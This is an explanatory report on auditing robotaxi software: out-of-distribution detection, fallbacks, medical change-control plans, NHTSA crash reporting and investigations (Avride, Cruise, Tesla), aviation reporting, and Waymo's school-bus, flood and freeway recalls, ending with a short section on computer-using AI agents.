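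Suppose a sensor produced readings of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 in training, and now produces 1.2. This may be an ordinary reading that happened not to occur before, or the one value that a new and dangerous object produces. The training data fit both possibilities, so a detector could be wrong whether it accepts or rejects the reading. More readings would narrow the gaps between examples, but some values would always fit both possibilities.

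Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

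They suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have helpful properties of this kind. Data from roads may lack these properties. A tram seen from the front can resemble a bus, and a network trained on few examples of trams may represent the two almost identically. The distance between their representations would then be small, even though a tram needs much longer to stop.

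The practical reply is to state the assumption and test it. The company could claim that its detector recognises trams, smoke and flooded roads, and support the claim with recordings that its engineers did not use to build the detector or choose its threshold. An auditor could add kinds of objects that the engineers had not been told about. Good results would support a claim about those kinds and others like them, but not a claim that the detector recognises everything new.

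### What happens after an alarm

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but a stopped car can become a hazard. Waymo's release criteria, as described by Favarò and colleagues, cover improper stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and cars that staff have to collect. California requires companies to report immobilised vehicles. It also lets local emergency officials close an area to robotaxis, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. A car that has stopped because its software can't interpret the scene may be unable to leave. Choosing a safe place to stop can also depend on the same sensors and software that caused the alarm.

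The company can instead narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for example by ending the service on rainy nights. The California DMV can also impose limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. Such limits work only for conditions that someone has identified and that the cars can recognise or the company can forecast. Rain may start during a ride, and the car then has to finish the trip or stop in conditions it is supposed to avoid. The company would also collect almost no driverless data in the excluded conditions, so it would need supervised driving or other new evidence before bringing rainy nights back.

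The third fallback is to ask a remote person. The connection may fail, or the cameras may miss something important. The person can also be wrong, as one of Waymo's remote assistants was about a stopped school bus. California's new rules set licensing and training standards for these staff, which may reduce mistakes but can't prevent a queue. Suppose the invented company has 40 assistants and each request takes two minutes. If a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask for help at once, the last car waits about 50 minutes. An auditor should test the fallbacks with many cars at once, and with a failed connection.

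### Change control for medical AI

Medicine has a more formal way to manage software that keeps learning. A company normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it changes an authorised medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. But under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it authorises the device. The company can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

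Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts. The first describes the planned changes, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays so that it works with another scanner. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the program, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks for the tests, and a version that doesn't meet them should not go into use. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. A plan can't cover a change to what the device is for.

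Passing such tests doesn't show that a program will work in every hospital. Garov and Chaudhuri name differences in patients and in hospital procedures as common causes of distribution shift. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developer had reported that the program ranked a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the figure was 63%. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alarms for 18% of all patients.

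A successful test at one outside hospital would not have shown that the program worked at the others. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that each hospital should test a program on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. The same argument applies to City B, which is much like a new hospital.

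A robotaxi company could adopt both practices:

| | Fixed in advance | Measured after each change |
|---|---|---|
| Medical change plan | Permitted changes, test methods and pass marks | The new version's accuracy, overall and for important groups of patients |
| Local validation | Lowest acceptable accuracy and highest acceptable number of alarms | Both figures for the hospital's recent patients |
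| Robotaxi release in City B | Permitted changes, pass marks for each condition, mileage limit and the events that stop expansion | Failures at tram crossings and on rainy nights, needless stops, and the monitor's misses and false alarms |

California already has part of this system. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. For a modified permit, the California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles throughout the ODD. In City B, test vehicles would encounter about 25 trams over that distance. Software that mishandles one tram in a thousand would have a 98% chance of handling all 25 correctly, so the safety case would need separate tram tests.

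Medical software is in one respect easier to retest than driving software, because a stored X-ray stays the same whatever the program concludes. Engineers can run every new version on the same images, whereas a driving release also needs closed-loop tests. Developers of both have to protect their test data. If the robotaxi company runs several candidates for each of its eight or nine releases a year on the same recordings and keeps the best, it gradually tunes its software to those recordings. An auditor can prevent this by withholding some recordings from the company and replacing them once the company has seen the results.

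## Incident reporting and official investigations

Engineers can test only the situations that they think of or that turn up in their data. Incident reports can reveal unsafe scenarios that they didn't know about. Waymo's recalls over stopped school buses, flooded roads and motorway construction zones all concerned faults that had got through its release process.

An auditor can learn from an incident even after the company has repaired the fault. If the company's tests included the situation and the software passed, the simulator or the pass mark was probably wrong. If the tests left it out, other cases may be missing for the same reason. The auditor can then write tests that vary the incident and withhold some from the company, because retraining on a crash may teach the software to handle only the junction where it happened.

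### What American companies must report

Most public information about individual robotaxi crashes in the United States comes from a legal order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It binds only the companies that NHTSA names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

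A robotaxi company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a tow truck took a vehicle away. It must report a less serious crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if there was any damage and the robotaxi either hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The main crashes it doesn't have to report are therefore those in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi and does little damage.

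The order applies if the driving software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company isn't exempt from reporting if the software handed over control just before impact. An unverified allegation in a news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Auditors need the version to see whether crashes cluster in one release, and the ODD entry to see whether the car had left the conditions its safety case covers. Without the written account, an outsider may know only that something failed, and safety statistics based on such coarse records can be badly misleading.

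### From a report to a recall

If reports suggest a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and then a more detailed engineering analysis. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall, which for driving software usually means an update. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. It opened one in November 2026 for Waymo's school-bus recall.

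NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis. The hypothetical robotaxi company would release five or six new versions during the evaluation and another 13 during the analysis. By the end, investigators could be reaching conclusions about software that none of the company's cars still run.

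The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2023) found that NHTSA's defect investigators were missing their own deadlines. Motor1 reported that 33 of the 35 investigations in the office's sample ran late. The targets then were 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and less than a year for an engineering analysis, and NHTSA has since given itself considerably more time.

### The Avride investigation

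Avride runs automated cars in Texas and has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. In May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin that Avride had reported under the order. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) reports that investigators saw cars in the crash videos change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One person allegedly suffered a minor injury.

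Every car had an operator in the driver's seat. According to Avride's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), the software could steer towards the next lane with so little warning that the operator had no time to prevent a collision. A company that relies on supervised operation as a safe stage before driverless service therefore needs evidence that its operators can react in time.

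| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January to 26 March | Avride releases three updates that restrict sideways movements |
| 27 April | The last of the three has reached every car |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 26 June | NHTSA asks Avride for more information |
| 7 August | Avride replies |
| 13 August | Avride's safety board decides that the earlier fault warrants a recall |
| 19 August | Avride files the recall, which covers 223 vehicles |

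Avride had finished the main repair nine days before the investigation opened, but the investigation still led it to review the crashes together, along with near misses and cases where an operator had taken over, and to put the fault on the public record. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report those near misses.

NHTSA's notice reports 16 crashes, while Avride's filing refers to 21 incidents, and neither explains the difference. The recall covers only sideways movements, so an auditor would still need to ask what Avride had done about cars that failed to slow for vehicles ahead or hit stationary objects.

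### The query into Tesla's Cybercab

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an "audit query" the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the query will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards do not apply.

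This is an audit in the strict sense, though the result may depend as much on interpretation as on engineering. If a standard sets requirements for a brake pedal, a car without one could either fail the standard or fall outside it. NHTSA is rewriting several of these standards. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla and the government both want to remove regulatory barriers but may disagree about the pace.

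The federal standards do not include a driving test for automated software, so even if NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, that will provide almost no evidence about how a Cybercab handles a busy junction.

### What the reports leave out

A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus or run a red light without touching anything, and then the company has nothing to report. Suppose the invented service opens in City B with all 1,000 cars, and one in ten of the trams it mishandles ends in a collision. Each release runs for six weeks and mishandles about six trams. There is a 56% chance that none of them ends in a collision, so the fault could last for a whole release without producing a report.

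The public can petition NHTSA about dangerous driving that causes no crash, but only if someone happens to see or film it. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the petitioner's supporting evidence was three links to videos.

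In 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses, total mileage or independent verification to the order. The agency says the order is an early warning of defects, not designed to compare companies, and that it can demand mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for a regulator that can demand data, but it leaves outsiders unable to calculate a crash rate. According to The Machine Record, Avride responded to the investigation by saying its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. Sixteen crashes would be 16 per million miles if its cars had driven one million miles, but about three per million if they had driven five million. Senator Markey's office (2026) also criticised gaps in NHTSA's data in a June 2026 letter, citing a Reuters investigation into Tesla's claims that its driver-assistance software is far safer than human drivers.

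Companies can also keep their answers to investigators from the public. When NHTSA questioned Tesla in 2025 about its robotaxi service in Austin, including the size of the fleet, Tesla asked the agency to keep its response confidential. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that no public version was available.

Companies also classify their own crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Avride filed in July 2026 about a crash between its stopped car and a pickup truck. Avride filed it as a monthly report, but the form records that the truck's airbag deployed, which should have made it a five-day report. This could be a clerical error in the original or the copy.

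In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to explain more than a hundred potentially delayed crash reports, after finding numerous crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened. NHTSA also asked about outages in Tesla's systems and communication faults in the cars. If crash damage can stop a car from sending its data, some of the unreported crashes may be among the most violent.

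### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, described a collision with a pedestrian in its first crash report to NHTSA but omitted that its car had then dragged her about 20 feet. In the crash, on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her underneath.

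Cruise later hired a law firm to review what had happened. The firm found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without saying aloud that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

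For an auditor, the dragging mattered more than the initial impact. A careful human driver might also have hit someone thrown in front of the car, but the car dragged the person because a fault in its software's crash response made it pull over. Any car running that software could have done the same, and Cruise recalled 950 of them.

NHTSA argues that verifying reports before companies file them would delay important information. An auditor can avoid this delay by checking the reports after they are filed. Serious crashes are rare enough that the auditor can compare every report with the video. For minor events, the auditor can draw a random sample from the raw logs, for instance from all cases of hard braking or unexpected contact. A sample of filed reports would miss any event that the company failed to report. An auditor who checks 59 random events and agrees with the company's classification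 of every one can be 95% confident that the company misclassifies no more than about 5% of such events.

### The cost of reporting and the case for confidentiality

NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours of staff time and costs about $253, and that the industry spends about $2.4 million a year on these reports. If the invented service also had to report ten near misses for each of its roughly 77 injury crashes a year in City A, the 770 extra reports would cost about $194,000, or less than half a cent per mile.

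Defining a near miss so that all companies count the same way would be harder, as would finding enough people at NHTSA to read the reports. NHTSA says its experience with thousands of reports suggests that those about minor crashes are less likely to lead to useful action. In 2025 it stopped requiring many of them, partly to concentrate on more severe crashes.

Companies have good reasons to want some confidentiality. A detailed account of a crash can show rivals how the software makes decisions. Lawyers can also quote it in court, which gives companies an incentive to write as little as possible. NHTSA replies that, apart from the three items companies may withhold, the public can already get most of this kind of information from police and crash databases.

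A partial solution would be to replace the name of each software version with a random code that stays the same across reports. Outsiders could then see when several crashes involved the same version without learning how it works.

### Rules in Europe and at the United Nations

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include many kinds of harm besides crashes. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), these incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The firm adds that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague. Reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days, according to another law firm, Jones Walker (2025).

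Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whom it binds so far, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed those rules along with other parts of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Robotaxis will remain largely outside Article 73 even then, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle law.

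UN Regulation 185, part of the package of global driving rules adopted in June 2026, is more relevant to robotaxis. According to Connected Automated Driving's summary of the draft rules, manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", which could include dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. UN News reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system. Under the treaty behind the regulation, governments have six months to object, so it can't take effect before late December 2026. The United States has not joined that treaty.

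The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, deals most directly with omissions like Cruise's. Companies commit a crime if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold required information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations. In 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

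### Would aviation's system work for robotaxis?

Aviation has an established practice of investigating without blame and a confidential system for reporting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

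The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, adds accounts to a public database and alerts the people who can correct a hazard. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a separate body investigates accidents.

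The system works because people gain something by reporting, trust the organisation that receives the reports and see it act on them. But voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. An increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more people have decided to report.

A robotaxi has no pilot who might report an incident to protect a licence, and the company that operates it holds most of the evidence. Remote assistants, test operators and engineers could still report what they see, but they would need protection from their employer more than from the regulator.

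Aviation's flight-data programmes may be a better model. Airlines automatically search their flight recordings for events such as unstable approaches. Many also pool data through MITRE, a non-profit organisation, which looks for hazards across the industry without identifying individual airlines. Robotaxi companies could search their logs in the same way for events such as a car coming within a second of a collision. These searches could miss road users that the cars failed to detect, so reports from passengers, police and other road users would also be necessary.

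Airlines often fly the same types of aircraft, so one airline's discovery can help another. Robotaxi companies mostly run different software, so one company's fix may be useless to its rivals. They could still learn from each other's incidents, because one fleet's near miss with a tram can become a test case for the others. A company could share the road layout and everyone's positions and speeds without revealing how its software chose a path.

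Legal protection for reporting would need tighter limits than in aviation, because a software fault stays in every car until the company repairs it, whereas a pilot's honest mistake usually ends with the flight. Reporting a near miss could reasonably protect a company from a fine, but it should not release the company from its duty to recall faulty software.

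## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When American school buses stop in the road to let children on and off, they flash red lights and swing out a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, driverless Waymo cars repeatedly drove past buses with their stop signs out, in some cases after first stopping. Regulators, a school district and Waymo documented much of what happened, so the case can be used to check what each step of an audit would have achieved.

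### A new release and an old feature

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way. According to Waymo, the features had not caused this before the release.

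Waymo put the release on most of its cars in mid-September. The first event it later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued before the bus had pulled in its arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring.

On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while students were getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that a local television station broadcast a video of it. This may be the same event that Waymo described, though in Waymo's account the car only slowed.

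The video led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given this mileage, investigators expected that similar incidents had already happened. Those 100 million miles gave no direct evidence of safety with respect to the fault, because the cars drove all of them before the August release.

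Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while analysing a rise in how often cars passed buses with the arm out. On 30 October, a company committee decided to issue a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. It also changed other parts of how the cars behave around buses, which makes it harder to tell what caused any later improvement or failure.

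On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles. The board had considered, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Every affected car already had the fix, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Waymo reported 12 citations for the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

### What Austin's cameras recorded

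The Austin school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, reports 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

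Five of the 19 incidents happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district about its software updates. They don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November and some of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA's director of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the pause. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

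In early December, the district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the tests. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, five more than in the November letter. These five happened when every car had the fix, unless the district was slow to find some older cases.

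Some of the passes may also have happened too early for Waymo's explanation to cover them. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that the district's videos covered the period from the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo's first known event. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a period that begins three months before the release. Neither outlet dated each event, so this is only weak evidence of a second cause. An auditor could settle this by matching each video to the software version on the car.

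### The remote assistant's answer

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an Austin school bus stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another car followed it.

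This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents. The day was clear, the road was dry, and there was no crash. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

The January incident differed from the fault in the recall. In the recall, the software moved the car because it ranked one goal above another. In January, the car stopped and the software sent a request for help, but a person gave the wrong answer. The November fix, as Waymo described it, would not have prevented that. An auditor would want to know why the software needed help in good light, and whether it could have rejected an answer that contradicted what the cameras recorded.

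### The second investigation and Waymo's defence

NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing, adds that the total is confidential.

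NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, so its query is not a finding that the fix failed. The January case suggests that at least some of them had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired. Outsiders also can't tell whether the cars passed buses more or less often after the fix, because a majority of an undisclosed total can't be turned into a rate.

Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same statement. The eight months since then include the summer holidays, which leaves about 20 weeks of school. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received about 34 in 20 weeks. If the statement is complete and the districts were watching as closely as before,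 the cars' behaviour has improved a great deal. This fits NHTSA's findings, because most of the incidents after the fix could have happened between November and March.

A citation requires somebody to record the event. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably additional cases in places where buses have no cameras.

A Waymo spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). That figure covers driving in general, and a fleet with that record could still be worse than people at one particular task.

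Comparing Waymo's cars with other drivers around school buses requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 a week in a 36-week school year. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week in the autumn, about 0.8% of the total. They did better than other drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.8% of all encounters with stopped buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to report how many stopped buses each of its cars had met.

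The absence of collisions is reassuring but limited evidence about the danger of each pass. Even if all 24 of Austin's recorded passes ended safely, the collision risk could still be as high as about 12% per pass, at 95% confidence.

### What could have caught the fault before release

Waymo's recall form doesn't describe the tests the August release went through, so any judgement about them has to be inferred from how the fault worked.

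Replaying old logs would probably have been the easiest way to find the fault. Old logs can mislead engineers about a new release, but here the old release had already been in the situation that mattered, standing still near a stopped bus. Engineers could have run the August release on recordings of those waits and flagged every plan to move before the bus's stop arm retracted. If the release would have moved early in one wait out of a hundred, 300 recorded waits would have given a 95% chance of at least one flag. After 100 million miles, the fleet had very likely recorded that many. The replay would have had to cover each wait in full, because the software might have changed its plan only after several seconds.

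A scenario test could also have caught the problem if it had required the car to stay still until the bus pulled in its stop arm. A test that counted only collisions would have passed the August release. The scene also had to give the software a reason to classify the car as being in the way, perhaps a bus standing at an angle across the lane or a city bus waiting behind. Engineers who tested the school bus rule and the priority vehicle rule separately could have found that both worked and missed the problem.

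This fault shows a limit of listing operating conditions. Any sensible list for an American city would include stopped school buses, and a data set could contain thousands of them. The August release made a known and apparently safe scenario unsafe, but no measure of coverage would have changed. Data leakage doesn't explain the fault, since nothing in the documents suggests that the cars had memorised particular stops.

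Nor could the company's crash record have given a warning, since the passes caused no crashes.

Waymo released the software in stages, and it reached most of the fleet about four weeks after the release date. Whether the staged release could have revealed the fault depends on how many cars had the software and whether anyone was counting how often they passed stopped school buses. From mid-September to 14 November, the fleet drove about 17 million miles and received 12 citations, or 0.7 per million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had run the release during the first four weeks, those cars would have driven about 800,000 miles and, at that rate, had a 57% chance of receiving no citations. A small fleet is a better test if the company counts the stopped buses its cars encounter instead of miles and deliberately sends the cars past schools.

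The rule that a car must not move while the arm is out is simple, so a runtime monitor is in principle well suited to catching this fault. If the cars already had Waymo's separate onboard check against traffic law in the autumn of 2025, the check did not block these paths. An auditor should then find out whether it lacked the rule, failed to detect the arm or used the same predictions as the main software.

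### What did catch it

Waymo's monitoring, a television station's video and the cameras on Austin's buses revealed the passes after release. Waymo deserves some credit for its monitoring, since its engineers found the cause within about a month of the first known event. But the video and the bus cameras, which were independent of the fleet, prompted the federal investigation and the district's demands. NHTSA's crash-reporting order did not help reveal the passes because there were no crashes to report.

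A camera on a school bus can catch passes that a search of the company's logs would miss, because the camera doesn't depend on what the car's software detected. It records human drivers in the same way, so it could supply a fair comparison between them and the robotaxis if someone counted encounters with stopped buses as well as violations.

### Why more local data did not end it

More recordings of buses help when a car fails to recognise a bus. In the incidents behind the recall, the cars had usually recognised the bus, since they slowed or stopped first. The software then ranked two goals wrongly, and more pictures of flashing lights would not have corrected that.

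The December session was also small. Two cars working for four hours, with an encounter every two minutes, would have met a bus 240 times. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 1,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passed 1.5 of them, the failure rate would be 0.15%, and the session would have had a 70% chance of showing no failure. Only the 1.5 is a real figure. A parking lot may also lack whatever triggers the fault, such as a queue of traffic or a second priority vehicle. Testing the car alone also would not have shown how a remote assistant would answer on a busy morning.

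Real failures are better material for an audit than extra buses in a parking lot. An auditor could ask for the district's 24 videos and the cars' recordings of the same events, then have engineers rebuild each event in a simulator and vary the angle of the bus, the traffic and the length of the wait. NHTSA's information request to Waymo covered some of the material this would require: video from at least 30 seconds before each violation, the exact software version, the software's planned paths, its predictions of what other road users would do, and every related test or simulation. A company that retained this material by default could answer an auditor within days.

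### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled its cars three more times in 2026 because they drove into places they should have avoided. Each time, as an interim remedy, it narrowed the conditions in which the cars operated.

| Recall | Events | Interim limit | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, 3,791 vehicles | A car met deep water on a 40 mph road on 20 April | Tighter weather limits and new map data, the same day | Still in development in May |
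| Freeway construction zones, 3,871 vehicles | Six events in Phoenix in April, seven cars near San Francisco on 18 May | Restrictions on freeway driving after each group of events | Installed between 16 and 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, 4,488 vehicles | Eleven events between 1 October and 9 November | No freeway driving anywhere in the country | None when Waymo filed the recall |

The flood recall is the simplest case. The software could slow the car for standing water and then drive into it, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that the car in the April event was empty. Limits based on weather and maps can work here because rain is easy to forecast and some roads are known to flood, but they wouldn't help if a water main burst.

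The freeway cases show that a repair can be too narrow. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing the ramps to planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. A month later, cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second resembles the school-bus fault, because the software again put a sensible goal above a more important one. An auditor could reasonably test for such conflicts as a separate category.

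Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways on the 25th. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between October and early November, without a collision or an injury. California's regulator said that the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones made them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It is not yet known whether the new incidents had the same cause as the old ones.

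Waymo could have limited the hours of service around Austin's schools more easily than it limited driving in floods, since a car's software can always check the time. This would have removed about eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours. It could also have led to more injuries if Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, because passengers would have gone back to human-driven cars. But that argument relies on an overall average, and Waymo has not published the figures that would show whether its cars are also safer than human drivers near stopped school buses.

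The return to freeway service became the test of Waymo's repair. Before the cars go back a third time, an auditor could ask for supervised drives past closed lanes in several cities, with a record of how many closures the cars met and how many mistakes they made. If the cars passed 300 varied closures without entering one, the auditor could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than about one in a hundred closures of that kind. A fleet that passes thousands of closures a month would need a far stricter limit, and therefore many more trials, most of them in simulation.

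## AI agents that work on computers

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work on a task by itself, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Developers train agents largely on practice tasks with automatic scoring, and sometimes on records of real use. Many tests of agents resemble the practice tasks, so a good score may be weak evidence of how an agent will handle a customer's real files and accounts.

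### No agreed operating conditions

The auditor of a robotaxi can start from a street map, a list of weather conditions and a count of miles. A computer agent's tasks are harder to list in advance, because the same agent may repair software and book flights, and its users invent new tasks as they discover what it can do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one release than between successive releases. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the variation within a release.

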